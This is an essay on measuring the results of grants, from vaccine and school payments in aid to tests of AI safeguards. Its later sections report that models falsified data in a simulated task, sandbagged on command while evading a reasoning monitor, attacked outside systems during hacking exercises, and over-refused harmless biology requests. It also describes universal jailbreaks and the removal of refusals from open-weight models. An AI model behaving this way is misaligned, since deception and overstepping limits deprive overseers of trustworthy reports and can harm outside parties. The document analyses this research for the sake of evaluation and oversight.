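In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig studied whether aid projects in unpredictable countries fare better when agencies give their staff more freedom to make decisions. He assembled data on more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 178 countries, including a rating of each project's overall success. He estimated how much freedom each agency gave its staff and used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was. Because some agencies grade more generously than others, he compared each agency's ratings in stable countries with its own ratings in fragile ones, then checked whether the difference was smaller for agencies that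 gave their staff more freedom.

Honig found that projects generally did worse in unpredictable places, but the drop was smaller for agencies with more freedom. The advantage was concentrated in work that is hard to check from outside, such as reforming a government department. He found no such benefit for roads and power lines, where a supervisor can see whether the thing exists. He also compared eight American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa in matched pairs, to see how control from headquarters affected the people doing the work. He thinks such control can work better where conditions are stable and the numbers track the goal.

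The sample is large, but the evidence on staff freedom comes from only nine agencies, which differ in other ways too. Agencies that give staff more freedom may also hire better people for difficult countries. The ratings also come from the agencies' own evaluation systems, so an agency that trusts its staff might be more forgiving when it grades their work in a war zone. Still, AI governance has both features that made tight control harmful in Honig's data. An election or a new model can overturn a plan within weeks, and an outsider can rarely see why an official changed their mind.

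GovAI's history is a good example of what Natsios feared. It began ten years ago on the speculative premise that AI would transform the world, at a time when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. There was hardly any law on advanced AI to influence, so a yearly list of policy outcomes would have been either empty or trivial. Lewars advises donors to treat a refusal to set ambitious, clearly defined targets as a warning sign, and a donor who followed that advice might have turned GovAI away. But other speculative projects from that time came to nothing, and a donor who never asked for results would have kept paying for them.

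Lewars's scheme is lighter than the systems that Natsios and Honig criticise. It sets a few outcomes and leaves the grantee free to choose how to pursue them, whereas staff on a tightly run aid project may need permission to change its activities. Attaching probabilities to the outcomes also lets grantees be ambitious, because they can list something at 10 percent and fail without disgrace. Lewars would even keep funding a group that missed every target if the work was hard enough, much as vaccine researchers go through many failed candidates. The scheme handles risky work better than work that is hard to measure. A funder can easily check whether a licensing law with a 10 percent chance has passed, but cannot as easily measure a gradual rise in the number of officials who understand AI.

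Outcome targets can also discourage a group from changing its plans. If a group has promised to pass one bill and a better opportunity appears during the year, it has a reason to stay with the first bill until the yearly review, like the Central American partner that felt bound to put up its building. The donor could let the group add new targets at any time while still scoring the old ones. The group would then have a recorded failure but could explain it, and a sensible donor should accept the explanation.

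Yearly scoring doesn't fit slow work well. According to the European AI Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, many of its grantees' court victories and campaigns in 2025 took years of continuous effort. The fund, which supports public-interest groups working on AI policy, gives some of them unrestricted grants so they can change strategy when politics changes. A lawsuit in its second year would score zero on "wins the case" however well it was going. A target with a later date would solve this, but the donor would have to wait longer to learn anything.

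Monitoring also creates paperwork for grantees. Lewars thinks a plan should take a grantee about half a day, and that reporting on the climate group's plan would take under ten minutes because each line either passed or didn't. Someone who had done this work inside a charity replied that it usually takes longer than half a day for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. GovAI, for example, lists three institutional funders for 2025, besides its smaller donors. Lewars agrees that funders should share a set of indicators, and says they should arrange this among themselves because a grantee has little power to insist. Aid donors made a similar commitment to coordinate their procedures in the Paris Declaration of 2005, but by 2010 they had met one of its 13 targets.

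### Credit for a law, and what the law does

Suppose a licensing law passes after five groups campaigned for it. Each group reports the law as a success, so a donor who funds all five may count five laws. If the law passed by one vote and each group won over one legislator, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without its work. If the law passed by a wide margin, perhaps none of the groups made any difference.

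Donors can look for evidence that a group had influence. Lewars says the best groups he has assessed could show that language in a law came from their work. He also suggests phoning congressional staff to ask which groups influenced the outcome. Other signs include edits to a bill and citations of a group's legal brief in a court's opinion. These signs are better evidence than press coverage, but they favour groups that write text over those that persuade people in private. Future Matters points out that publicly claiming credit can also damage the relationships a group depends on, because few politicians want voters to hear that a lobbyist wrote their bill.

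Defensive work leaves even less evidence of its effect. Founders Pledge funds polling and press work to protect Britain's AI safety institutions while they are politically vulnerable. The group doing the work has already placed stories in *The Times* and the *Financial Times*, but these are outputs. The intended outcome is that the institutions survive, which they might have done without the grant.

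The donor can at least ask for two probabilities, one with the grant and one without. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, which sells a tool for this, explains why a single forecast misleads. Donors give to projects that already look promising, so the chance of success among projects they fund overstates what their money adds. If a bill has a 65 percent chance of passing with the grant and 62 percent without it, the grant adds three percentage points. Nobody can check that difference for a single bill, because the donor either made the grant or did not. Over many grants, a donor could compare funded projects with similar ones that just missed funding, as with the fellowship applicants.

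Even a law that one group clearly caused may not lower the risk. Lewars counts a new law as an outcome, which it is for the group that campaigned for it. For reducing catastrophic risk, it is closer to an output, like a written safety policy, because it has no effect until developers change what they do. The government may fail to enforce it, or it may bind the company that trains a model but not the smaller companies that modify the model afterwards, a difficulty that GovAI's researchers have studied. A donor could add a second target for developers to have stopped a dangerous practice within two years of the law passing.

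Monitoring AI governance grants works only if people agree on what is dangerous. Lewars concedes that no monitoring plan can settle whether slowing down AI development is good on balance. One donor may think a slowdown gives safety researchers time to catch up, while another may think it lets less careful developers in other countries take the lead. The second donor would count a law that slows development as a loss, even if it passed on schedule and was fully enforced.

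## Payments for vaccinated children and grants for enrolled pupils

Vaccination is easier to judge than an AI law, because almost everyone wants infants to be vaccinated and it is fairly easy to count those who are. In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine (DTP3).

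The count came from the governments' own records. Clinics reported their doses, and the health ministry turned the reports into a national figure. Gavi later explained that its board had chosen this method because it needed up-to-date figures and wanted to strengthen governments' data systems instead of setting up parallel ones. But this meant governments measured the result that earned them the money, a conflict of interest that AI developers also face when they test their own models.

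### Children in the records and children in the surveys

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination figures with nearly 600 household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers about their children's injections. It covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and used a statistical model to estimate coverage in years without a survey. It then tested whether the gap between official and surveyed coverage was wider when a country was receiving Gavi's payments, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time shared by all of them.

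By 2006, the 51 countries in Gavi's scheme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the estimate from surveys was 7.4 million, with a 95 percent uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million. At $20 per additional child, it would have owed about $150 million based on the survey estimate.

According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, six countries overstated their increase about fourfold, ten more than doubled it, and 23 overstated it by less. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100 percent, while surveyed coverage was closer to 50 percent. But eight countries reported smaller increases than the surveys found and so claimed less money than they could have, which officials inflating their figures for the money wouldn't do. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, suggests in its post *Can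 the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) that these countries may have had honest officials and poor statistics, or that both the official and survey figures contained large errors.

Household surveys aren't fully reliable either. Mothers have to remember which injections their children had, and Gavi thought this might be why surveys usually find lower coverage than official estimates. In a published comment on Lim and colleagues, David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University noted that surveys and official figures disagreed in both directions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. As the Center's post pointed out, the study's own check showed only that the mothers' answers were about 70 percent consistent, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

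Even so, forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the true figure to be 13.9 million, mothers would have had to leave out nearly half of the newly vaccinated children. Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, a review by Norway's statistics office, that surveys may instead overstate coverage, because interviewers often miss the families that vaccinators struggle to reach.

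The Norwegian reviewers considered the results robust but questioned how the payments were counted. Lim and colleagues had combined Gavi's advances for children a country planned to vaccinate with its rewards for children the country reported vaccinating, so false reports do not explain all of the $140 million difference. The reviewers also studied four countries in detail and found understaffed clinics, people who did not see why accurate records mattered, and uncertain figures for how many children lived in an area. These problems can produce wrong totals without anyone trying to cheat a donor.

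Gavi had looked for errors in the records from the start. Between 2001 and 2005, its auditors checked reported doses against the records at health facilities. According to *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, they could not find support for at least a fifth of the doses in 20 of the 47 countries. But an audit of paperwork can't catch a nurse who ticks the box for a child who never had the injection, so someone has to visit the family to check.

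### What Gavi changed

Gavi suspended the payments after the study came out, but noted that it had found no misuse of funds. A task force that included the study's lead institution reviewed the data, and Gavi ended the scheme from 2013. The replacement depends less on a single number. The development magazine D+C reports that in countries with DTP3 coverage below 70 percent, 60 percent of the possible total is a fixed payment. The rest comes from $20 for each additional child vaccinated with DTP3 and $20 for each additional child vaccinated against measles.

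Gavi also tightened its checks. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Victoria Fan and Kate McQueston, 2014) describes new rules under which countries needed an independent assessment of their records and two household surveys every five years. If the estimates differed by more than 5 percent, the government had to explain the gap and present a plan to improve its data. The previous year's rules had only "encouraged" countries with discrepancies to do better. Fan and McQueston welcomed the change but warned that the checks might expose over-reporting without making the records more accurate.

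There is some evidence that they were right. *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* notes that from 2011 to 2015, 32 of the 73 countries eligible for Gavi's help had a gap of more than 10 percent between their records and surveys. In Tanzania, which qualified for $4 million in performance payments under the new scheme, 45 percent of districts reported DTP3 coverage above 100 percent in 2017. Gavi's *Deep dives*, a set of country reviews from 2018, attributes this mainly to poor population data. If a district is estimated to have 1,000 infants but has 1,200, it can vaccinate 1,050 of them and report 105 percent coverage.

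Payment may be only a small part of the problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's fund UNICEF correct governments' vaccination figures when other evidence contradicts them. Their average correction for low-income countries was less than one percentage point in 1999, but by 2017 they were lowering these countries' figures by an average of six points. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* could not determine why the corrections grew, and says that WHO and UNICEF may have become stricter.

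*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to avoid the inflated records, and estimated that Gavi's support raised vaccination rates against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by about eight percentage points. The estimate covers all of Gavi's support, so it doesn't show that the $20 payments caused the rise.

### Governments that mislead donors, and schools that mislead governments

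Official figures could also have become less accurate after 2000 for reasons unrelated to Gavi. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, tested this by comparing DTP3 with the measles vaccine, for which the original scheme paid nothing. The same clinics give both vaccines, and the same mothers have to remember them. If poor records or bad memories alone explained the growing gap between official and surveyed coverage, it should have grown about equally for both vaccines.

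They used 91 surveys from 41 African countries, and each comparison in the table removes another possible explanation.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Official DTP3 coverage after 2000, compared with before | 13 percent higher |
| That rise, compared with the rise in surveys | 4.6 percent greater |
| The extra rise in official figures for DTP3, compared with the same extra rise for measles | 2.3 percent greater |

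The last figure is the best evidence that the payment itself distorted the records, and it is fairly small. When the researchers compared yearly changes instead of levels, the distortion was about 4.5 percent. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the researchers' summary of the work, puts the average overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5 percent across the 41 countries. The gaps were much larger in Niger and Mali, where coverage in the records was about twice that in the surveys.

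The school figures went wrong for a different reason. Several African governments replaced primary school fees with a grant to schools for each pupil, so a head teacher who reported more pupils got more money. Sandefur and Glassman compared official enrolment with 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. The gap between the two was 2.4 percentage points before a country abolished fees, and it grew by about 10 points afterwards.

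| Country and period | Official enrolment | Enrolment in household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998 to 2003 | 56.4 to 74.2 percent | 82.3 to 78.7 percent |
| Kenya, 2003 to 2008 | 74.2 to 82.0 percent | 78.7 percent in both years |
| Rwanda, 2005 to 2010 | 81.9 to 98.7 percent | 85.4 to 87.3 percent |
| Tanzania, 1999 to 2004 | 49.3 to 86.2 percent | 35.0 to 73.1 percent |

When Kenya abolished fees in 2003, its official enrolment figure was still below the surveyed one, so the rise in the records was more misleading than their level. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues found in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* that poorer pupils entered the free schools while richer ones left for private schools, with no net increase in public enrolment. In Tanzania, which abolished fees in 2001, surveys confirmed a very large rise in enrolment, so per-pupil grants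 don't always distort the count. The estimate of 10 points also comes from only 21 pairs of surveys in 14 countries.

Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misled donors about how many children were vaccinated, but that schools misled governments about how many pupils were enrolled. This affects who has a reason to correct the records. A government that profits from an inflated vaccination count may not welcome a survey, but an education ministry that is paying for pupils who don't exist should want one as much as any donor.

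A survey can show the ministry that its national total is wrong, but rarely which schools are responsible. In Tanzania, the yearly system for collecting farm data covers roughly 10,000 villages, while the national household panel covers about 250 every two years, too few for a government to decide how to divide money among all of them. Sandefur and Glassman therefore suggest larger surveys that link households to local schools and clinics, so that officials can check the records against the surveys and still use the records for everyday decisions.

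### In school but not learning to read

Even accurate enrolment figures would not have measured how much children learned. Universal primary schooling by 2015 was one of the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals, and the share of children in school was an official indicator of progress. Many of those children were learning very little. According to the World Bank's World Development Report for 2018, three-quarters of third-year pupils in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not understand a sentence such as "The name of the dog is Puppy". In a 2018 survey of rural India by the education charity Pratham, about 97 percent of children aged 6 to 14 were in school, but only about half of fifth-year pupils could read a second-year text.

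Governments did offer evidence of quality, though it often came from too low in the results chain. In a presentation on Ethiopia's schools, Shiferaw (2014) reported that net enrolment in the first eight grades had risen from 21.6 to 85.4 percent. As an example of better quality, he cited a rise in the share of properly qualified teachers in grades 4 to 8 from 25 to 91 percent in eleven years. But qualified teachers are only an output, and he also noted that repetition and dropout rates had not changed significantly.

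Ethiopia's count of pupils was doubtful as well. Sandefur and Glassman report that primary enrolment in 2011 was 86.5 percent in official data but 64.5 percent in survey data. A donor who relied on the official figure would have overestimated how many children were in school and would not have known whether they were learning.

### Paying for exams in Ethiopia and Rwanda

Britain's aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), tried paying for something closer to learning. From 2012 it offered Ethiopia up to £10 million a year for increases in the number of pupils who sat the national exam at the end of tenth grade, and in the number who passed. For each measure, DFID offered £50 per additional boy and £85 per additional girl, or £75 and £100 in the four least developed regions. An additional girl from one of those regions who sat and passed the exam could earn the government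 £200. DFID hired an outside firm to check the marking and compare the national results with records at a sample of schools.

DFID paid Ethiopia £15.6 million over three years, but Tobin, Allsop and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the Pilot Project of Results-Based Aid in the Education Sector*, could not detect any effect on how many pupils sat or passed the exam. They looked for extra cheating and corruption and found none. Ethiopia would probably have had the extra pupils anyway, since the size of the next exam class was largely predictable from the number of children already in ninth grade.

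The payment formula made this worse, because it compared each year only with the year before. Suppose 10,000 girls in a region sit the exam one year, 9,000 the next and 10,000 the year after. DFID would pay nothing for the fall and then £85,000 for the return to 10,000. DFID also calculated increases separately for each region, so in the first year it owed £0.9 million even though the national total had fallen. With other baselines the evaluators tried, DFID would have paid between £2 million and £11 million in total.

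Counting passes was a particularly poor way to measure learning because Ethiopia graded pupils against each other. An A in a subject required a score at least two standard deviations above the average. If every pupil had answered ten more questions correctly, the average would have risen by ten and nobody's grade would have changed. The only realistic way to get many more passes was to have more pupils take the exam.

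The pilot was a weak test of whether such payments can work. Few regional officials or head teachers had heard of it in its first two years, and the payments were small compared with the several hundred million dollars that Ethiopia could get from larger aid projects. The scheme covered the whole country, so the evaluators had no regions without payments for comparison and relied on earlier trends and private schools instead. But the pilot shows that a donor can pay for honest, independently checked results and still get almost nothing for its money.

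Rwanda's pilot had similar problems. DFID paid £5.4 million over three years, partly for increases in the number of pupils who took the exams at the end of primary, lower secondary and upper secondary school. The number who took the upper secondary exam rose by 49 percent between 2011 and 2014. Clist, Whitty, Holden and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Results-Based Aid in Rwandan Education*, traced the final jump in this number to an unusually large group of pupils who had started secondary school in 2009, when the government introduced nine years of free basic education. These pupils were already well on their way to the exam when the pilot began. Across all the exams, results that departed from the expected trend were as likely to be below it as above it.

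About £1.2 million of the money was for improving teachers' English. In a sample tested in 2012, 3 percent reached at least an intermediate level, and in 2014 the figure was 49 percent. But the 2014 test was different and was given under different conditions, and the British Council expected these changes to raise the scores. Nobody knows how much the teachers' English improved. The evaluators thought the good result had probably harmed policy by creating a possibly false impression of success. Safety tests of AI models can mislead in the same way if the questions change from one year to the next.

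A later trial in Rwanda had better results by rewarding learning directly. Researchers randomly assigned contracts across 164 primary schools. Some teachers could earn more for their pupils' progress and the quality of their teaching, while others kept a fixed wage. *How Rwanda Tied Teacher Pay to Student Learning*, by IPA, which helped run the trial, reports that by the second year the new contracts had roughly doubled how fast pupils learned. Researchers could use the fixed-wage schools to estimate how much the children would have learned without the bonus. The money also went to teachers, who could change what happened in the classroom, whereas DFID had paid a government whose head teachers often didn't know about the offer.

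### When it is safe to pay for a result

The result a donor pays for has to be close to the benefit the donor wants. A child who has really had three doses of the DTP vaccine is safer, but a teenager who sits an exam may have learned nothing. Goodhart's law does less harm when donors pay for vaccinations, because the only honest way to raise the count is to protect more children. A funder of AI safety can't count the final benefit, so it would have to pay for an earlier outcome, such as attacks becoming harder.

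Someone with no stake in the payment also needs to check the result on site, which for vaccines means visiting families. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) adds that both the funder and the recipient must find the check credible. Otherwise, a government that loses money will blame the survey.

Surveys are often too imprecise to set payments for vaccinated children. In a country with 500,000 infants a year, one percentage point of coverage is 5,000 children, or $100,000 at Gavi's old rate of $20 per child. If a survey could be off by four points in either direction, the payment could be $400,000 too high or too low, which is more than the $300,000 a government would earn by raising coverage three points. It makes more sense to pay according to the records and use surveys to look for large discrepancies.

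The recipient must also expect to lose more from a false claim than it gains. Suppose a survey has a one-in-four chance of exposing inflated figures. If the government only has to return the $20 when caught, each invented child still earns it $15 on average. False claims would become unprofitable only if it had to return more than $80 for each one, since a quarter of $80 is $20. That penalty would be harsh on a country whose only fault was an outdated census. Better surveys would be fairer, because a three-in-four chance of detection would reduce the necessary penalty to about $27.

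Before signing, the two sides should agree on a forecast of what would happen without the payment. Tobin and colleagues recommend paying only for increases above an earlier trend, measured over perhaps five years. That would not have been enough in Rwanda, where the large group of pupils broke from the trend, so the donor would have had to look at how many children were already in each grade. The Rwanda evaluators warn that governments usually know more than donors about which improvements are already expected, so a government can agree to be paid for them.

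These conditions protect a donor from paying for nothing, but they don't guarantee that paying for results is better than other kinds of aid. Clist (2018) reviewed eight projects that DFID funded this way and found that their range of success and failure was broadly similar to that of other aid projects. The checks also cost money, and Tobin and colleagues expect them to be expensive in countries where the approach is new. The Rwanda evaluators advise against using this kind of aid when there is no good measure to pay for.

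## Tests of AI safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute

Household surveys let donors check vaccination figures without relying on the governments that earned money from them. The nearest equivalent for AI safeguards is for outsiders to ask a model for dangerous help and record how hard it is to get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does this for the most capable models. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests.

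The time specialists need to get past an AI system's safeguards is a candidate outcome indicator. If that time has risen from minutes to days, attackers probably find it harder too.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this increase a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

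Two models and one subject are limited evidence for that conclusion. AISI does not name the companies, so the difference may reflect how careful each developer was rather than progress from one half-year to the next. The 10-minute figure is also unusual, because the expert used an already public weakness to break the first model but had to find a new one for the second. The first company could have added hours to its time just by fixing the known weakness. Expert time also measures only the first attacker's effort, because later attackers can copy the method. If someone published the new weakness, breaking the second model would take minutes until its developer fixed it.

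### Newer results from 2026

AISI has continued testing but has not published a second trends report. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, which makes the hours a human needs to find a jailbreak a less reliable measure of a model's safety.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, contains the most recent published result on how quickly AISI's experts can break a model's safeguards. AISI tested the models in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes as results came in. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

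The 2026 result of "within hours" is not comparable with the 7 hours of 2025. The first concerns hacking and the second biology, which companies defend more heavily. The 2026 testers could also see information that a real attacker can't, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback on what its filters had flagged. The results of the English tests for Rwandan teachers were not comparable with each other either.

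One remedy would be to have each year's testers attack an old model as well as the new one. Suppose last year's team broke the 2025 model in 7 hours, and this year's team, with better tools, breaks it in 2 hours and the new model in 6. The new model is three times as hard to break as the old one, but comparing this year's 6 hours with last year's 7 would suggest that safeguards had become slightly worse.

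### What counts as a successful attack

AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. However, AISI also reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Timing how long an expert takes to jailbreak a model does not help to show whether a novice could act on the answers.

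The published times also cover only the search for a jailbreak. An attacker planning a biological weapon would probably need help many times over several months, and the developer might notice. OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them. A model that takes an hour to jailbreak could be safer than one that takes ten hours if its developer catches most misuse within a day and nobody monitors the other model.

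Safeguards also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests AI models, measured both correct and mistaken refusals by GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models. Astra also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to Astra being more cautious about biology in general.

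### Attackers can choose their model

The 42-fold difference was measured on one of the best-protected subjects. AISI found that some recent models could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Even within a single model, jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biological weapons, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI attributes most of this variation to how much effort each company puts into its defences and where it chooses to use them.

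An attacker who knows about these differences will choose the model with the weakest safeguards that is still capable enough. If one company raises the time needed to break its safeguards from 10 minutes to 7 hours and a rival with an equally capable model stays at 10 minutes, the average is over three and a half hours, but the attacker still needs only 10 minutes. A government that wanted to track misuse risk should therefore watch the shortest time among all models above some level of ability, rather than the longest, which mainly shows what developers can do if they try.

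Open-weight models are usually near the bottom of that ranking. Anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

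The protection on closed models therefore has a time limit. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If a well-protected closed model acquires a new hacking skill in January, an open-weight model may acquire it between May and August. AISI argues that even this delay is valuable because defenders can use it to prepare. If a safeguard takes 70 hours to break instead of 7, fewer people get through during the delay, but the delay stays the same length.

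### Safety scores that measure ability

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked many AI systems, and compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10 percent of the differences in attack success. A company can't assume that its next model will be harder to misuse just because it is more capable.

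The low figure is a good sign for the indicator, however. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether popular safety tests measure anything apart from general ability. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. They used this combination as each model's ability score and calculated how closely each safety test's results correlated with it.

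Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general ability. TruthfulQA is supposed to measure whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, but it largely measured how much the model knew. Tests of whether models could recognise morally wrong actions had the same problem. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety research, which is what the title refers to. Resistance to jailbreaks was among the measures that did not simply rise with ability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

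Ren and colleagues wanted developers of safety tests to report how strongly scores correlate with models' ability, and AISI's comparison with GPQA is a check of this kind. A test with a high correlation still has value, because patients are safer if smarter models give fewer wrong medical answers. But the correlation should matter more to a funder choosing between research grants than to a patient, because the funder could mistakenly credit safety research with an improvement that would have happened anyway, as with DFID's exam payments in Ethiopia.

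### Better safeguards and higher risk

As safeguards improved, models also got better at giving the help that safeguards are meant to block. In late 2024 AISI first saw models write laboratory instructions that its graders judged workable. By mid-2025 models had overtaken experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs. Among people without scientific training, the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a leading model as with only the internet. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54 percent would have succeeded with the model. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but AISI's internal studies also found that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

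According to the 2025 report, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. AISI said in 2026 that the doubling had sped up.

A simple model shows how the two trends combine. Let N be the number of people who seriously try to carry out an attack in a year, and s the chance that one of them succeeds without AI. A model's full help multiplies that chance by h. The chance of getting past the safeguards is b. People who fail to get past them are left with the unaided chance, so

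expected successful attacks per year = N × s × [b × h + (1 − b)]

The number of hours AISI's experts need to find a jailbreak affects only b, and b doesn't always fall when the hours rise. Suppose 100 people try to find a jailbreak, all as skilled as AISI's experts. Seventy would give up after an hour, and the other 30 would keep going for weeks. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, everyone succeeds and b is 100 percent. If it takes 7 hours, only the 30 succeed and b is 30 percent. If it takes 14 hours, the indicator has doubled but b is still 30 percent.

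The table uses those values of b, and all its other figures are also invented. In the last column, anyone the safeguards stop switches to an open-weight model that multiplies the chance of success by 10.

| | This year | Next year, better safeguards | Next year, old safeguards | Next year, better safeguards and an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trying (N) | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
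| Chance of success without AI (s) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Effect of full help (h) | × 3 | × 20 | × 20 | × 20 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (b) | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| **Expected attacks per year** | **0.003** | **0.010** | **0.030** | **0.020** |

The better safeguards prevent two-thirds of next year's expected attacks, but the risk still more than triples from this year's level. It would more than double even if the number of people trying stayed at 100. To keep the risk at this year's level, the safeguards would have to let through only about 5 percent of the people who try. The open-weight model halves the safeguards' benefit, even though the closed model and its test results are unchanged.

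The formula probably overstates the benefit of safeguards because it treats the chance of getting past them as unrelated to the chance of success afterwards. Someone who will spend weeks looking for a jailbreak is also more likely to persist in a laboratory. If the 70 people who give up after an hour would mostly have failed anyway, stopping them prevents very few attacks. On the other hand, the formula leaves out that safeguards may also slow down determined attackers or expose them to the police.

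OpenAI's two releases in 2026 also combined stronger safeguards with greater hacking ability, though nobody can say whether total risk rose or fell. In July the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. In September it found Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol. But Astra was also the first model to reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, gave both models 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

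### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In aid evaluation, officials may tidy their records before an inspector arrives, but measuring a rice crop doesn't make it grow faster. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance so that its developers think it is too weak to need safeguards.

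Testers check whether a model is deliberately underperforming or has noticed that it is being tested mainly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found none in which a model's reasoning mentioned an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

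By September 2026, remarks about possibly being tested were common in some tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested Astra for three days. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent.

In Apollo's simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a fall by a factor of about 200, which is much larger than AISI's factor of 42. But Astra so often recognised that it was being tested, and the testing time was so short, that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved.

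OpenAI tried to avoid the problem with more realistic tests. It simulated how Astra would have continued more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as getting around security controls, in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning more often than Sol did, in 9.6 percent of cases against 2.8 percent. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model had done so, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is better evidence of improvement than Apollo's short test could provide, but removing those cases works only if a model that recognises a test mentions it in its reasoning.

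Astra's written reasoning is also a less reliable guide than its predecessors'. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for instance in alternating capitals or without certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol, whose reasoning was of similar length, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over its written reasoning could in principle recognise a test without mentioning it there.

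OpenAI then told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. The experiment shows only that Astra can do this when told to, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so on its own initiative. But finding no sandbagging in a search like AISI's is weaker evidence that Astra does not sandbag than it was for the models of 2025.

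Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it seemed to have internet access. It attacked software suppliers outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 runs when its instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the whole situation was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the test overstates the danger. AISI is still investigating, and notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated.

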